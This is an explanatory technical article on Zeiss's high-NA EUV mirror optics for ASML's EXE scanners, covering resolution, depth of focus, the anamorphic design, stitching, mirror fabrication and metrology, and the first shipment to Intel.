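# Carl Zeiss SMT's high-NA EUV optics for ASML's EXE machines

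## What a larger numerical aperture does, and what Zeiss supplies

Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor business of the German optics group Zeiss, is based in Oberkochen and makes the optics for the EXE machines of ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of lithography equipment. These machines print the finest layers of a chip onto a silicon wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The EXE series differs from ASML's older NXE series mainly in its numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light reaches the wafer. The NA is 0.55 in the EXE machines and 0.33 in the NXE machines, so engineers call the EXE machines "high-NA". ASML shipped the first of them, an EXE:5000, to the American chipmaker Intel in December 2023. According to *Zeiss und ASML planen Hyper-NA-EUV mit numerischer Apertur von mindestens 0,75* (Braun, 2026), high-NA had only just reached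 series production in October 2026.

*High-NA EUV imaging* (Bilski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Zeiss and ASML, calls the 67% increase in NA unprecedented in relative terms. The previous big step, when ASML put water between the lens and the wafer of its older machines, raised the NA by 45%.

### From mask to wafer

ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV* (2024) compares a lithography scanner to a slide projector, though a scanner shrinks the image. The mask, which corresponds to the slide, is a reflective plate that carries the enlarged pattern of one chip layer in a light-absorbing material. A first group of mirrors, the illuminator, shapes the light from the source and spreads it evenly over a narrow strip of the mask. A second group, the projection optics, collects the light reflected by the mask and forms a reduced image in the photoresist, a light-sensitive film on the wafer. The mask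 and wafer move in step until the whole pattern has passed through the illuminated strip. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes. A 0.33-NA machine shrinks the pattern by a factor of four in both directions, while high-NA optics are anamorphic, which means that they shrink it by a factor of four in one direction and eight in the other.

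Scanners for longer wavelengths use glass lenses. EUV scanners can't, because most materials absorb EUV light. Air absorbs it too, so the light has to travel in a vacuum. *The High NA EUV exposure tool* (van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, 2023) charts the refractive indices of the elements at 13.5 nm. They are all close to 1, so even a perfectly clear lens would hardly bend the light.

Unfortunately the same fact spoils ordinary mirrors. Light reflects where the refractive index changes, and if it barely changes, a single surface sends back almost nothing. The way out is to add up many weak reflections. A multilayer mirror consists of thin molybdenum and silicon layers in alternation, and each pair of layers returns a little light. If the pairs have the right thickness, these faint waves leave the mirror in step and reinforce one another. The condition is Bragg's law, which physicists first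 worked out for crystals:

m × wavelength = 2 × d × sin α

Here d is the thickness of one pair, α is the angle between the ray and the mirror surface, and m is a whole number. For light perpendicular to the surface and m = 1, d is half a wavelength, or 6.75 nm. The reflective stack on a mask is about 300 nm thick, according to *High-NA EUVL*, an article by imec, the Belgian chip research centre that runs a high-NA laboratory with ASML. That is enough for about 44 pairs. Each mirror in the optics has over 100 layers, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, so at least 50 pairs.

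Even then, the best such mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so ten in a row would pass less than 3%. Leaving out one mirror brightens the image by more than 40%, and van Schoot and colleagues propose doing this in a later illuminator.

For high-NA, the mirrors' more serious weakness is their sensitivity to angle. When a ray comes in obliquely, the extra path from one pair of layers to the next gets shorter. At 11 degrees from the perpendicular, the shortfall is just under 2%, or a quarter of a nanometre per pair. Over 44 pairs it grows to about 11 nm, most of a wavelength. Waves from the top and bottom of the stack are then out of phase, and much of the light cancels. The reflectivity curve that van Schoot and colleagues show collapses at around 11 degrees. A larger NA prints finer detail but widens the range of angles, which makes this problem worse.

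### Resolution

The NA is the sine of the half-angle of the cone of light that converges on the wafer. An NA of 0.33 corresponds to a half-angle of 19 degrees and an NA of 0.55 to 33 degrees.

The width of the cone matters because of diffraction. A regular pattern of lines splits light into separate beams, called diffraction orders, which spread further apart as the pattern gets finer. The optics must catch at least two of these beams to print lines, because the lines come from interference between beams, and a single beam lights the wafer evenly. The finest lines are printed by lighting the mask at an angle, so that the undiffracted beam just fits inside one edge of the cone and the first diffracted beam just fits inside the opposite edge. The sines of their angles then differ by twice the NA. Since that difference also equals the wavelength divided by the pitch (the distance from one line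 to the next), the smallest printable pitch is wavelength / (2 × NA). Resolution is usually given as half of this pitch, called the half-pitch.

Real processes fall short of this ideal, and engineers put the shortfall into a coefficient, k1:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / NA

ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k1. How close a factory gets to that limit depends on the illumination, the mask, the resist and many other parts of the process.

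For an NA of 0.33, wavelength / NA is 40.9 nm. *Status and outlook of EUV optics at ZEISS* (Kaumanns, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) assumes a k1 of 0.32, which gives a half-pitch of 13 nm. For an NA of 0.55, the quotient drops to 24.5 nm, and a k1 of 0.33 gives 8 nm. The two k1 values are nearly equal, so the whole gain comes from the optics rather than from a more demanding process. At the k1 limit of 0.25, the half-pitches would be 10.2 and 6.1 nm, so a 0.33-NA machine cannot get below 10 nm in one exposure, however much the process improves.

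The EXE:5000 has achieved the 8 nm half-pitch. Imec's *High NA EUV lithography* (2026) reports that imec used one in 2024 to print lines in resist at 16 nm pitch in a single exposure. Imec expects the smallest pitch that a factory can make with good yield to be above 16 nm. Its finished metal lines of 2025 had pitches of 20 nm with one manufacturing method and 18 nm with another, which are half-pitches of 10 and 9 nm.

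If every feature on a chip shrinks by the ratio of the two apertures in both directions, transistor density rises by a factor of (0.55/0.33)², or 2.8. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* gives 2.9, evidently from rounding the shrink to 1.7 before squaring it, and Zeiss rounds further, to "three times". All three figures hold only for a chip on which the optics alone set the size of every feature, and real chips have many coarser layers. Zeiss also suggests that computing power will grow by an even greater factor, which does not follow from the optics.

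### The price in depth of focus

A wider cone also comes to a point more abruptly. If the wafer sits a distance z out of focus, a ray at the edge of the cone and a ray along its axis no longer arrive in step. Their paths differ by z × (1 − cos θ), where θ is the half-angle, and for moderate angles this is close to z × NA² / 2. The image stays usable as long as the mismatch remains below some fixed fraction of a wavelength. Solving for z gives the second formula of lithography, with another process coefficient, k2:

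depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / NA²

Increasing the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 therefore leaves about (0.33/0.55)², or 36%, of the original depth of focus. Using the exact cosine instead of the small-angle approximation gives 34%. Both figures agree with the simulations imec cites, which predict that the depth of focus shrinks by a factor of 2 to 3.

Chipmakers have to use thinner resist because the image must be sharp through the full height of the film. They need thin films anyway, because a line 8 nm wide tends to topple if it is much taller than twice its width, so imec wants resist below 20 nm. But in imec's experiments, thinner films made the edges of the lines rougher and the pattern harder to see in the electron microscopes used to check it. In *Depth-of-Focus enhancement in High-Numerical Aperture EUV lithography*, Libeert, Franke and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted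 the illumination, the shapes on the mask and the mask's absorber. They reached an acceptable common depth of focus for horizontal lines at pitches of 20, 40 and 60 nm. In February 2026 imec still listed depth of focus among the remaining challenges.

For a given resolution, a shorter wavelength gives more depth of focus than a larger NA, as eliminating NA from the two formulas shows. But the industry keeps to 13.5 nm and enlarges the aperture instead, because the mirrors work less well at shorter wavelengths. Below about 13 nm, van Schoot and colleagues explain, light penetrates deeper into the multilayer, and the mirror then works over a narrower band of wavelengths and angles. Less of the source's light gets through, and the optics and mask have to be larger. The industry may enlarge the aperture again, as Braun reports that Zeiss and ASML are planning an NA of at least 0.75 for a half-pitch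 of about 5 nm. By the same formulas, that would need a k1 of 0.28, closer to the limit than today's, and would leave little more than half of high-NA's current depth of focus.

### Contrast

Bilski and colleagues consider high-NA's gain in contrast as important as its gain in resolution. The higher contrast helps even with features that a 0.33-NA machine can print.

The reason is that light arrives in grains. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a photon from the older 193 nm machines, so the same dose (the energy per unit of area) contains 14 times fewer of them. At 63 mJ/cm², a realistic dose, only some 43 photons fall on each square nanometre. Chance alone gives one contact hole more photons than its neighbour, and the holes come out in different sizes. At the extreme a hole fails to open, or two merge, and the chip may be dead. Bilski and colleagues express the variation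 as

variation in size = k4 × (1 / contrast) × √(photon energy / dose)

with k4 as one more process coefficient. The square root is the usual statistics of counting: four times the photons, half the relative scatter. "Contrast" here means the steepness of the image at the edge of a feature. Where brightness falls off steeply, a few photons too many or too few barely move the edge.

A chipmaker can therefore make holes more alike either by raising the dose, which slows the machine, or by improving the contrast. Catching more diffraction orders improves the contrast.

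Before any EXE machine existed, ASML and Zeiss could test the effect of a larger numerical aperture on a small 0.5-NA exposure tool at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The test pattern, a hexagonal array of contact holes at 16 nm half-pitch, was printed once with settings that imitated a 0.33-NA machine and once with high-NA-like settings. Van Schoot and colleagues report that the local variation in hole size fell 28%, from 4.36 to 3.15 nm. The dose also fell, from 63 to 57.5 mJ/cm², while the holes stayed nearly the same size (15.8 and 15.6 nm). Defects in the microscope's field of view fell from seven to none.

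Both figures improved, even though a lower dose by itself should have made the variation about 5% worse. Putting the results into the formula gives a rise in contrast of roughly 45%, if k4 stayed the same, which is close to the 40% ASML advertises for the EXE:5000. The defect count is less reliable because it is based on only seven defects in one field of view.

On the real scanner, imec later found 18 to 42% less variation in holes and pillars at 29 nm pitch than with 0.33-NA exposure, and needed about 60% less dose to print them at the right size. Berkeley's 28% reduction in variation falls within that range. The dose reduction is far larger than Berkeley's 9%, but the patterns were different, and a process engineer has some freedom to use extra contrast either to reduce variation or to lower the dose and expose wafers faster.

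### Who makes what

ASML has used Zeiss optics in all its lithography systems since the late 1980s. For the high-NA machines, Zeiss builds two modules in Oberkochen. The illuminator weighs about 6 tonnes and has more than 25,000 parts. The projection optics weigh about 12 tonnes and have more than 40,000 parts. The illuminator is the more familiar design. Its many small mirror facets can send light onto the mask from directions selected to suit the pattern, and Bilski and colleagues state that no light is lost as long as those directions fill at least a fifth of the available cone. The projection optics are a new design, and Zeiss has to control their mirror surfaces to less than a tenth of a nanometre.

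ASML supplies the rest of the machine. It builds the light source in San Diego, the module that holds and moves the mask in Wilton, Connecticut, and the wafer module at its headquarters in Veldhoven, where it also assembled the first complete machine. Five of the eight main parts, including the wafer stage, are common to high-NA and 0.33-NA machines. This reuse was meant to lower the risk, and it left a large share of the new technology, and of the risk, in the optics.

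To get these optics, ASML agreed to buy 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT for €1 billion in cash, a deal the two companies announced on 3 November 2016. In the press release on the agreement, ASML (2016), the company also undertook to support Carl Zeiss SMT over six years with about €220 million for research and development and about €540 million for capital expenditure and the supply chain. The €1 billion went to Carl Zeiss SMT's parent company as the price of the shares, so the direct support for high-NA was about €760 million. Part of that support resembles an advance payment, since the companies agreed to take it into account in the later price of the optics. Competition authorities in Germany and South Korea and China's commerce ministry had cleared the purchase by the end of June 2017, according to ASML (2017).

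Carl Zeiss SMT stayed within the Zeiss group after ASML took its stake. ASML stated in its annual report for 2025 that Carl Zeiss SMT's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can produce. James (2026) noted this in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, when Zeiss opened the first building of its expansion in Oberkochen, four years after breaking ground.

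## Why the optics shrink the image differently in two directions

The cone of light that converges on the wafer begins as a narrower cone at the mask. Optics that shrink an image widen the angles of the light by the same factor, so

NA at the mask = NA at the wafer / demagnification

For a 0.33-NA machine, with its factor of four, this gives 0.0825, or a half-angle of 4.7 degrees.

The mask reflects the light, so the incoming and outgoing cones of light are on the same side of it. Light arriving perpendicular to the mask would reflect straight back into the illuminator, so the illuminator sends it in at about 6 degrees from the perpendicular, tilted along the scan direction. The mask reflects it at the same angle on the other side of the perpendicular. The axes of the two cones are therefore about 12 degrees apart, and the cones overlap unless each has a half-angle below about 6 degrees.

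The cones in a 0.33-NA machine have a half-angle of 4.7 degrees and barely fit without overlapping. With an NA of 0.55 and the same demagnification, the NA at the mask rises to 0.1375 and the half-angle to 7.9 degrees, so the cones overlap. If the optics instead shrink the pattern by a factor of eight, the half-angle drops to 3.9 degrees, which leaves more room between the cones than in the 0.33-NA machine.

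### The rejected remedies

In *Anamorphic High NA Optics enabling EUV Lithography with sub 8nm Resolution*, a talk from Zeiss and ASML, Heil, Kneer and colleagues (2015) considered tilting the light further, to 9 degrees, instead of using eightfold demagnification. That separates the cones, but the steepest rays then strike the mask at about 17 degrees, and the multilayer stops reflecting at around 11.

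A steeper angle also lengthens the shadows on the mask. The absorber that forms the pattern stands 55 to 70 nm above the mirror, according to van Schoot and colleagues. At 17 degrees, an absorber 60 nm high casts a shadow 18 nm long. An 8 nm gap on the wafer is 32 nm wide on a fourfold mask, so the shadow covers more than half of it. Features this small call for wave optics, but the geometry gives the right idea. *Improving the resolution of extreme-UV lithography scanners*, an SPIE article by the ASML and Zeiss designers, describes simulations in which a fourfold 0.55-NA lens printed vertical lines successfully but horizontal ones poorly. Horizontal lines run across the scan, so the tilted light has to pass over their edges.

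Shrinking the pattern by eight in both directions solves the shadowing problem but makes the exposed field too small. The industry's standard mask is a 6-inch (152 mm) square, on which the pattern for a 0.33-NA machine takes up 104 by 132 mm. Shrunk by eight, that pattern covers 13 by 16.5 mm on the wafer, a quarter of the usual field, so the machine has to make four times as many exposures. The designers estimated that even with much faster stages, it would print fewer than 100 wafers per hour, the minimum they considered economic.

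A larger mask would have solved that problem too. At eightfold demagnification, the pattern for a full field would measure 208 by 264 mm. But no mask that large existed, and the designers did not consider it economically viable to change the format.

### Four times across, eight times along

ASML and Zeiss presented a quarter-field design in 2013. According to van Schoot and colleagues, the way forward came in 2014 with the realisation that the two directions have different requirements. The cones have to clear each other only along the scan, because the light tilts only that way. Across the scan, they can be as wide as 7.9 degrees without overlapping. The optics therefore need to shrink the image by a factor of eight only along the scan, and can keep the factor of four across it.

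| Optics | Tilt | Half-angle along the scan | Field from a 6-inch mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 NA, 4× | 6° | 4.7° | 26 × 33 mm | Works |
| 0.55 NA, 4× | 6° | 7.9° | 26 × 33 mm | Cones overlap |
| 0.55 NA, 4× | 9° | 7.9° | 26 × 33 mm | Shadows, poor contrast |
| 0.55 NA, 8× | 6° | 3.9° | 13 × 16.5 mm | Too few wafers per hour |
| 0.55 NA, 4×/8× | 6° | 3.9° | 26 × 16.5 mm | Works, with half the field |

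The optics shrink the 104 mm by 132 mm mask pattern by a factor of four along the first dimension and eight along the second, producing a half field of 26 mm by 16.5 mm.

The multilayer can also reflect the wider cone of light across the scan. The cone is elliptical at the mask, and its steepest ray, which lies diagonally between the two directions, arrives at about 10.5 degrees. This is slightly less than the angle of about 10.7 degrees in a 0.33-NA machine, even though the high-NA optics have a much larger aperture.

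The pattern on the mask is stretched to compensate, so the printed image has the correct proportions. A 10 nm square on the wafer is a 40 by 80 nm rectangle on the mask. Heil and colleagues compare this to widescreen cinema, where an anamorphic camera lens squeezes a wide scene onto the film and a matching projector lens spreads it out again. The unequal reduction doesn't harm resolution, because resolution depends on the cone of light at the wafer, which is round. In *High NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step* (2021), Gräupner, Kürz and colleagues give the same resolving power for both directions.

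The effect of mask errors, however, does depend on direction. An error of 1 nm in the mask pattern becomes 0.125 nm on the wafer along the scan but 0.25 nm across it, so the widths of vertical lines are more sensitive to mask errors than those of horizontal lines. Heil and colleagues therefore also studied factors of 4.8 and 7.5, which spread the same half field over a 124 mm square on the mask. In their simulations, these factors made vertical lines about 20% less sensitive and left the image almost unchanged. They considered these factors better for the mask, but ASML built its machines with factors of 4 and 8.

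### Faster stages

With half fields, a wafer needs twice as many scans. Each scan is half as long, so the total exposure time stays the same, but the stages spend more time stopping and reversing between scans. To reverse twice as often in the same total time, the wafer stage needs about twice the acceleration.

The mask stage has to move eight times as fast as the wafer instead of four, which doubles the requirement again, to about four times the acceleration. According to *High-NA EUV lithography enabling Moore's law in the next decade* (van Schoot, Troost and colleagues, 2017), motor power grows with the square of the product of mass and acceleration, so the same stage would need 16 times the power. The existing motor could not manage the acceleration, and an improved one would still have needed about nine times the original power, so ASML also designed a lighter stage. In a test, the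 new motor positioned its load to within 0.37 nm, against a requirement of 1.1 nm.

The designers expected these stages and more light from the optics to allow more than 150 wafers per hour. ASML's 2023 roadmap listed the EXE:5000 at 150.

### The hole in the mirror

The anamorphic design deals with angles at the mask. Near the wafer, the projection optics had a similar problem that needed a different solution.

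The last mirror, M6, sends the final cone of light down to the wafer, and the mirror before it, M5, must not block that light. As the cone widens, the light has to strike M5 at larger angles, which also vary more from ray to ray. Heil and colleagues concluded that standard multilayer coatings could not reflect light at such large and varied angles. Their solution was to drill a hole in the mirror so that light could pass through it instead of around it, much as in many reflecting telescopes. The rays then strike the mirrors at smaller angles.

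The mirrors also reflect more light at smaller angles. Van Schoot, Troost and colleagues estimate that the optics could transmit up to twice as much light as those of the NXE:3300, an early 0.33-NA machine. Because the light reflects off six mirrors in turn, a 12% improvement at each roughly doubles the light that gets through.

But no light can reach the wafer from where the hole is, so the cone has a dark centre, the central obscuration. Heil and colleagues found in simulations that the resulting loss of contrast is tolerable if the obscuration stays below about 20% of the cone's radius, which is 4% of its cross-sectional area. With an obscuration of that size, they saw no effect on the range of focus and dose in which 12 nm gaps print correctly.

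The loss depends on the pattern. The two beams that print the finest lines pass near opposite edges of the cone, well away from the hole, but the beams for coarser patterns are closer together. At a pitch of 24.5 nm, when one beam is at the edge of the cone, the other is exactly in the centre, where the hole blocks it. This agrees with simulations by Bilski and colleagues, in which horizontal lines began to lose contrast at a pitch of around 26 nm.

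Most of that loss can be avoided by switching off the parts of the illumination whose diffracted beams would end up in the hole. A simple version of this lights only 14% of the available cone, and the illuminator wastes light when it fills less than 20%. Optimisation software found another arrangement that performs equally well and lights 20%.

Bilski and colleagues found a use for the obscuration when printing contact holes. If some of the light is aimed straight at it, the obscuration blocks the undiffracted beam while the first diffracted beams on either side get through. Those beams interfere to produce a pattern twice as fine, which sharpens the main image. This raised contrast by about 10% but required 2.5% more dose.

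### A large AI processor in half a field

A full field covers 858 mm² and a half field 429 mm². According to *Stitching enablement for anamorphic imaging*, a 2020 paper from imec and ASML, most applications use chips smaller than a half field. Processors for AI data centres are an exception.

Nvidia's Rubin processor consists of two connected dies (single pieces of silicon) of around 800 mm² each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). Each die takes up about 93% of a full field and is nearly twice the size of a half field. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* estimates the area of Microsoft's Maia 200 at 836 mm². Neither figure comes from the chip's designer, but the dies would have to be almost 50% smaller than reported to fit in a half field. Both chips belong to the 3 nm generation, which does not use high-NA, so the smaller field is a problem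 for their successors.

Designers can divide such a processor into smaller dies. Four dies of 400 mm² would provide the same silicon as Rubin's two, and each would fit into a half field. But more data would then have to move between dies, which takes more energy than moving it within one. Alternatively, designers can keep the large die and print it in two exposures. According to Design & Reuse's *Intel Foundry and ASML Collaborate to Accelerate Industry Readiness*, Intel lets its customers either plan a chip to fit the half field or use Intel's stitching for a larger one.

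### Stitching

In stitching, the machine prints one half of a layer and then the other half next to it, using one mask or two. Wires that cross the seam have to join up. One way to ensure this is to overlap the ends of the lines slightly, so that a narrow band of the wafer receives both exposures.

Only the layers printed with high-NA need a seam. The coarser layers can still come from full-field machines, provided half fields and full fields line up. Van Schoot and colleagues imitated this combination on 0.33-NA scanners and measured alignment errors of 0.6 to 0.8 nm, within the specification of 1.1 nm.

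Imec began practising stitching on a 0.33-NA scanner long before a high-NA machine was available. According to the 2020 paper, patterns were out of place within 10 micrometres of the black border, the dark frame around the pattern on the mask. Stray light from each exposure also affected its neighbour. It was safest to keep a band of about 1 micrometre along the seam free of critical structures. That works for some layouts, but designers then have to know where the seam will be and route the finest wires elsewhere.

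Later trials put fine patterns across the seam. By 2023 imec had joined lines at pitches of 36 and 24 nm, and contact holes at 48 nm. At 36 nm pitch the line width varied by less than 1 nm, though van Schoot and colleagues noted that feature sizes varied more at the seam than elsewhere. In *Stitching insights towards high numerical aperture extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2025), Wiaux, Davydova and colleagues found conditions for a robust seam in vertical lines at 28 nm pitch. All these pitches are well above the 16 nm that high-NA can print, so the trials did not show that a seam works at the finest dimensions.

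If the second exposure lands slightly to one side, every line has a kink in the overlap, and if it lands too far away, the lines may not meet. The blurred edge of each image also adds light to the other. In addition, the dark parts of a mask are not completely dark. This matters most for "low-n" absorbers, newer materials with a low refractive index that improve contrast. The masks in *The performance evaluation of at-resolution stitching on NXE* (2025) reflected about 13% of the light from areas that should have been black. A designer can allow for this elsewhere on the chip, but in the overlap it adds to the light of the other exposure. Imec suppresses the reflection by covering these areas of the mask with gratings too fine to print.

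The first results from a real high-NA scanner are encouraging but limited. *OPC and modeling solution to support 0.55 NA EUV stitching* (Xu, Zeng et al., 2025) used wafers from the machine in the joint ASML-imec laboratory to test software for optical proximity correction, which alters the shapes on the mask so that they print correctly. A model calibrated on single exposures also predicted the doubly exposed areas well. Line widths there were sensitive to stray light, so the software needs accurate measurements of it. Where the software cut the layout in two also mattered, because a poor cut left edges out of place across the seam. With a good cut, simulated stitching came close to a single exposure and tolerated only slightly less variation in dose. But these simulations left out mask errors and misalignment between the two exposures, which may well be the hardest part in a factory.

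### A longer mask

A longer mask would make the seam unnecessary. With the present optics, a full field needs a pattern of 26 × 4 = 104 mm by 33 × 8 = 264 mm, which is too long for a 6-inch mask but fits on a 6-by-12-inch one (152 by 305 mm). The mask would be longer only in the direction of the scan, so the light cones and the two demagnifications could stay the same. But the mask stage would have to move a heavier mask over twice the distance, and mask makers would need new equipment.

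The industry has returned to larger masks, the option that the designers ruled out a decade ago. In September, ASML and TSMC announced a plan for a pilot line for these masks by 2031 and for machines ready for advanced production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Intel and Samsung also support the change, but only TSMC attached a schedule to it (Chen, 2026, *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*). Until the new machines are ready, chipmakers using high-NA for a very large processor will have to divide it or stitch it.

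ASML also expects the larger masks to make the machines faster. Its chief technology officer, Marco Pieters, put the productivity gain at 40%, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026). Full fields halve the number of scans, but each scan is twice as long, so the machine saves time only on the turns between scans. For that saving alone to produce a 40% gain, the turns would have to take up 57% of the time on today's half-field machines. That seems high for layers that need a large dose and therefore slow scans, so the projection is probably based on modest doses or includes other improvements.

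## How the mirrors are made and measured, up to the first shipment to Intel

A wider cone of light needs wider mirrors. According to Zeiss, a high-NA mirror is about twice as large as a mirror for a 0.33-NA machine and ten times as heavy. Doubling a block's length, width and thickness multiplies its volume by eight, so a similar increase in weight is expected. Each mirror takes about a year to make. In *High NA EUV optics*, Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues (2021) compare a mirror enlarged about a million times to the 850 km length of Germany, which implies that the mirror is about 0.85 m across.

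The optics shrink the image by different factors in two directions, so the mirrors have no rotational symmetry. This makes them harder to shape and measure.

### From blank to mirror

Grinding cuts a blank to nearly the right curve, and polishing removes the damage that grinding leaves. Ion-beam figuring then takes a few atoms' depth off chosen spots, which is hard to do with a polishing tool because it rubs over a wider area. In a vacuum, a narrow beam of charged atoms knocks other atoms out of the surface, and a computer moves the beam more slowly over high spots than low ones. The mirror doesn't flex during this work because no tool presses on it.

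Zeiss then measures the mirror and corrects the remaining errors over several rounds. In June 2021 Wischmeier and colleagues reported shape errors below 0.5 nm rms (root mean square, the typical height of the deviations), which was still far too much. A bump changes the path of the light by twice its height, once on the way in and once on the way out. For six mirrors with independent errors of 0.5 nm, the total is 2 × 0.5 × √6, or 2.4 nm. This is almost a fifth of a wavelength, while opticians usually want less than a fourteenth for a sharp image.

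Three months later Gräupner and colleagues wrote that the mirror surfaces had to be controlled to less than 30 picometres (pm), or 0.03 nm. Six mirrors with errors of 30 pm would disturb the light by about 0.15 nm in total, a ninetieth of its wavelength. Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues (2022) reported in *ZEISS EUV Optics* that the first mirrors were within their final specification by June 2022.

The multilayer goes on last, and it can spoil the shape again. If the layers are 0.1% too thick, the error adds up over 50 pairs to about 0.3 nm, ten times the 30 pm limit. The right thickness also varies across the mirror with the angle of the light. Under Bragg's law, the pairs must be about 1.5% thicker where the light arrives at 10 degrees from the perpendicular than where it arrives head-on.

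Zeiss checks the coating with a reflectometer, which shines EUV light on the mirror and records how much comes back. Bihr and colleagues reported that a reflectometer for the large mirrors was working and that the first coatings met their targets for total reflected light and for its evenness across the cone. Evenness matters because the two beams that form a line strike different parts of the mirror, and if one returns dimmer than the other, the line loses contrast.

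### What each kind of error spoils

Surface errors differ in width as well as height, and their width determines what they do to the image. A ripple on a mirror acts as a weak diffraction grating. It sends a little of the light off to the side, at an angle (in radians) of roughly the wavelength divided by the distance between crests. The illuminated strip on the wafer measures 26 by 1.6 mm, so a rough estimate shows where this light lands if the mirror is a metre away:

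| Distance between crests | Sideways shift at the wafer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 m (the whole mirror) | 16 nm | Distorts the pattern |
| 1 mm | 14 µm | Spreads haze within the strip |
| 1 µm | 14 mm | Throws light out of the strip |

Wischmeier and colleagues sort the errors the same way, across widths spanning six orders of magnitude. Shape errors make lines too wide or too narrow and misalign them with the layer below. Medium-scale roughness lowers the contrast by spreading haze over areas that should stay dark. The finest roughness adds no haze but dims the image, so the exposure takes longer.

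Gräupner and colleagues reported medium-scale roughness of 42 to 61 pm rms after polishing, close to the final targets. They measured it at sample positions with an interferometer that views about 5 mm at a time, so these figures do not cover the whole surface. The roughness can be smaller than the width of a silicon atom (210 pm) because each reading averages the heights of many atoms.

A standard estimate of the share of light that a rough mirror scatters is

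scattered share = (4π × roughness / wavelength)²

With a roughness of 42 to 61 pm, each mirror scatters 0.15 to 0.32% of the light, and six mirrors together scatter about 1 to 2%. Equally rough mirrors would scatter about 1/200 as much in a machine that uses 193 nm light.

### The measuring machine

Zeiss can only correct errors that it can measure. Peter Kürz, who heads the high-NA business at Zeiss, says in a Zeiss press release that no suitable measuring technology existed, so Zeiss and ASML developed it in parallel with the optics. This was risky because a delay in the measuring machine would also have delayed the mirrors.

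Interferometry is the usual way to measure surfaces this accurate. An interferometer splits a laser beam in two, reflects one part from the mirror and the other from a reference surface, and recombines them. The combined light is bright where the two waves arrive in step and dark where they arrive out of step. With a common red laser of 633 nm, the brightness goes through a full cycle for every 316 nm of height. An error of 30 pm is about a ten-thousandth of a cycle, too little to see directly, so the instrument moves the reference in small known steps and calculates the height at each point from how the brightness changes.

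An interferometer works best if its reference wave has nearly the same shape as the mirror. For a complicated surface, a hologram can bend the laser beam so that every ray should strike the mirror perpendicularly, and any remaining mismatch counts as an error. But a flaw in the hologram looks exactly like a flaw in the mirror. If a mirror is rotationally symmetric, one can tell them apart by turning the mirror, because its own errors turn with it. This simple check doesn't work for the high-NA mirrors, which no longer match the hologram after a turn. They also have more extreme curves than older mirrors and sag more under their own weight, so the measuring machine has to support them much as the scanner will.

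Zeiss's public descriptions give the size of its machine but not its optical layout. It weighs about 150 tonnes and stands in a vacuum chamber five metres in diameter and ten metres long. Kürz calls it the most complex machine Zeiss has produced. The vacuum is necessary because the refractive index of air changes with temperature. A change of a thousandth of a degree alters the optical path through a metre of air by about 1 nm, more than 30 times the error Zeiss is looking for.

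Zeiss says that if one of its mirrors were as large as Germany, the largest unevenness would be less than 100 micrometres. Scaled down by a factor of a million, that is less than 100 pm, or one ångström. This agrees with Kaumanns and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that the surface shape was controlled to better than one ångström. Wischmeier and colleagues used 20 µm for the same comparison, which corresponds to 20 pm. The two figures are compatible because 20 pm is an rms value, and the highest bump on a surface is usually several times the rms. The same distinction probably explains why the 2024 limit looks looser than the 30 pm given in 2021.

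Gräupner and colleagues instead scaled the mirror up to the size of France, with no mountain higher than 15 µm. France is about 1,000 km across, so the largest error on the actual mirror would be only 13 pm, smaller than the typical error in the German version. The French comparison must be too flattering, unless the 15 µm means something other than the highest point. Bihr and colleagues had already used Germany and 0.1 mm for the smaller mirrors of the 0.33-NA machines, so the German comparison is too coarse to show progress between generations. It does distinguish these mirrors from other kinds, since on the same scale the bumps would be 2 cm high on a space telescope mirror and 5 m high on a household mirror.

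### Holding the mirrors still

Even a perfect mirror degrades the image if it moves. Kaumanns and colleagues say the optics control the tilt of each mirror to better than 0.1 nanoradian. A tilt of this size raises one edge of a mirror 0.85 m wide by 85 pm relative to the other. The reflected light turns through twice the angle, or 0.2 nanoradian, and lands 0.2 nm off target after a metre. This is small compared with the 1.1 nm that ASML allows for the alignment of two layers, but the errors from six mirrors and many other sources must together fit within that limit.

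To illustrate how precisely a mirror's tilt is controlled, Bihr and colleagues describe the mirror aiming a laser beam at a golf ball on the moon. At a distance of 390,000 km, an angle of 0.2 nanoradian spans 8 cm, nearly twice the width of a golf ball. A tilt of about 0.05 nanoradian would fit the comparison.

To keep the projection optics stable, Zeiss builds them around two frames. The force frame carries the mirrors, and the sensor frame carries the interferometers that track their positions. Separating the frames prevents the forces that steer a mirror from disturbing the instruments that measure it. Workers glue each mirror into its mount, test how the finished module vibrates, clean it, and check it for leaks. They then align the whole system. Zeiss rehearsed part of this process with aluminium dummies in place of the mirrors.

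The hole in the optics changed the mathematics used to align them. Opticians normally describe a lens's errors as a sum of standard shapes, the Zernike polynomials, which are independent of one another over a full disc. When the disc has a hole in the middle, these shapes are no longer independent, so correcting one term also changes the best values of others. ASML and Zeiss therefore switched to Tatian polynomials, which remain independent when the centre is missing.

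### From Oberkochen to Oregon

Zeiss had begun producing the first mirrors and frames by March 2020, according to *High-NA EUV lithography optics becomes reality* (2020). It delivered the first illuminator to ASML on 31 March 2023 and the first projection optics on 11 July 2023. Development had taken about ten million working hours, or roughly 6,000 person-years.

On 21 December 2023 ASML shipped the first EXE:5000 to Intel. The machine travelled in modules to Intel's D1X factory near Hillsboro, Oregon, where it had to be reassembled. AnandTech's *ASML Patterns First Wafer Using High-NA EUV Tool, Ships Second High-NA Scanner* reported in 2024 that the assembly was nearly complete and that another EXE:5000 was being shipped to a customer ASML did not name. According to Malik, in *The Future Of EUV*, Intel's machine exposed its first wafer in the third quarter of 2024, six to nine months after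 it shipped.

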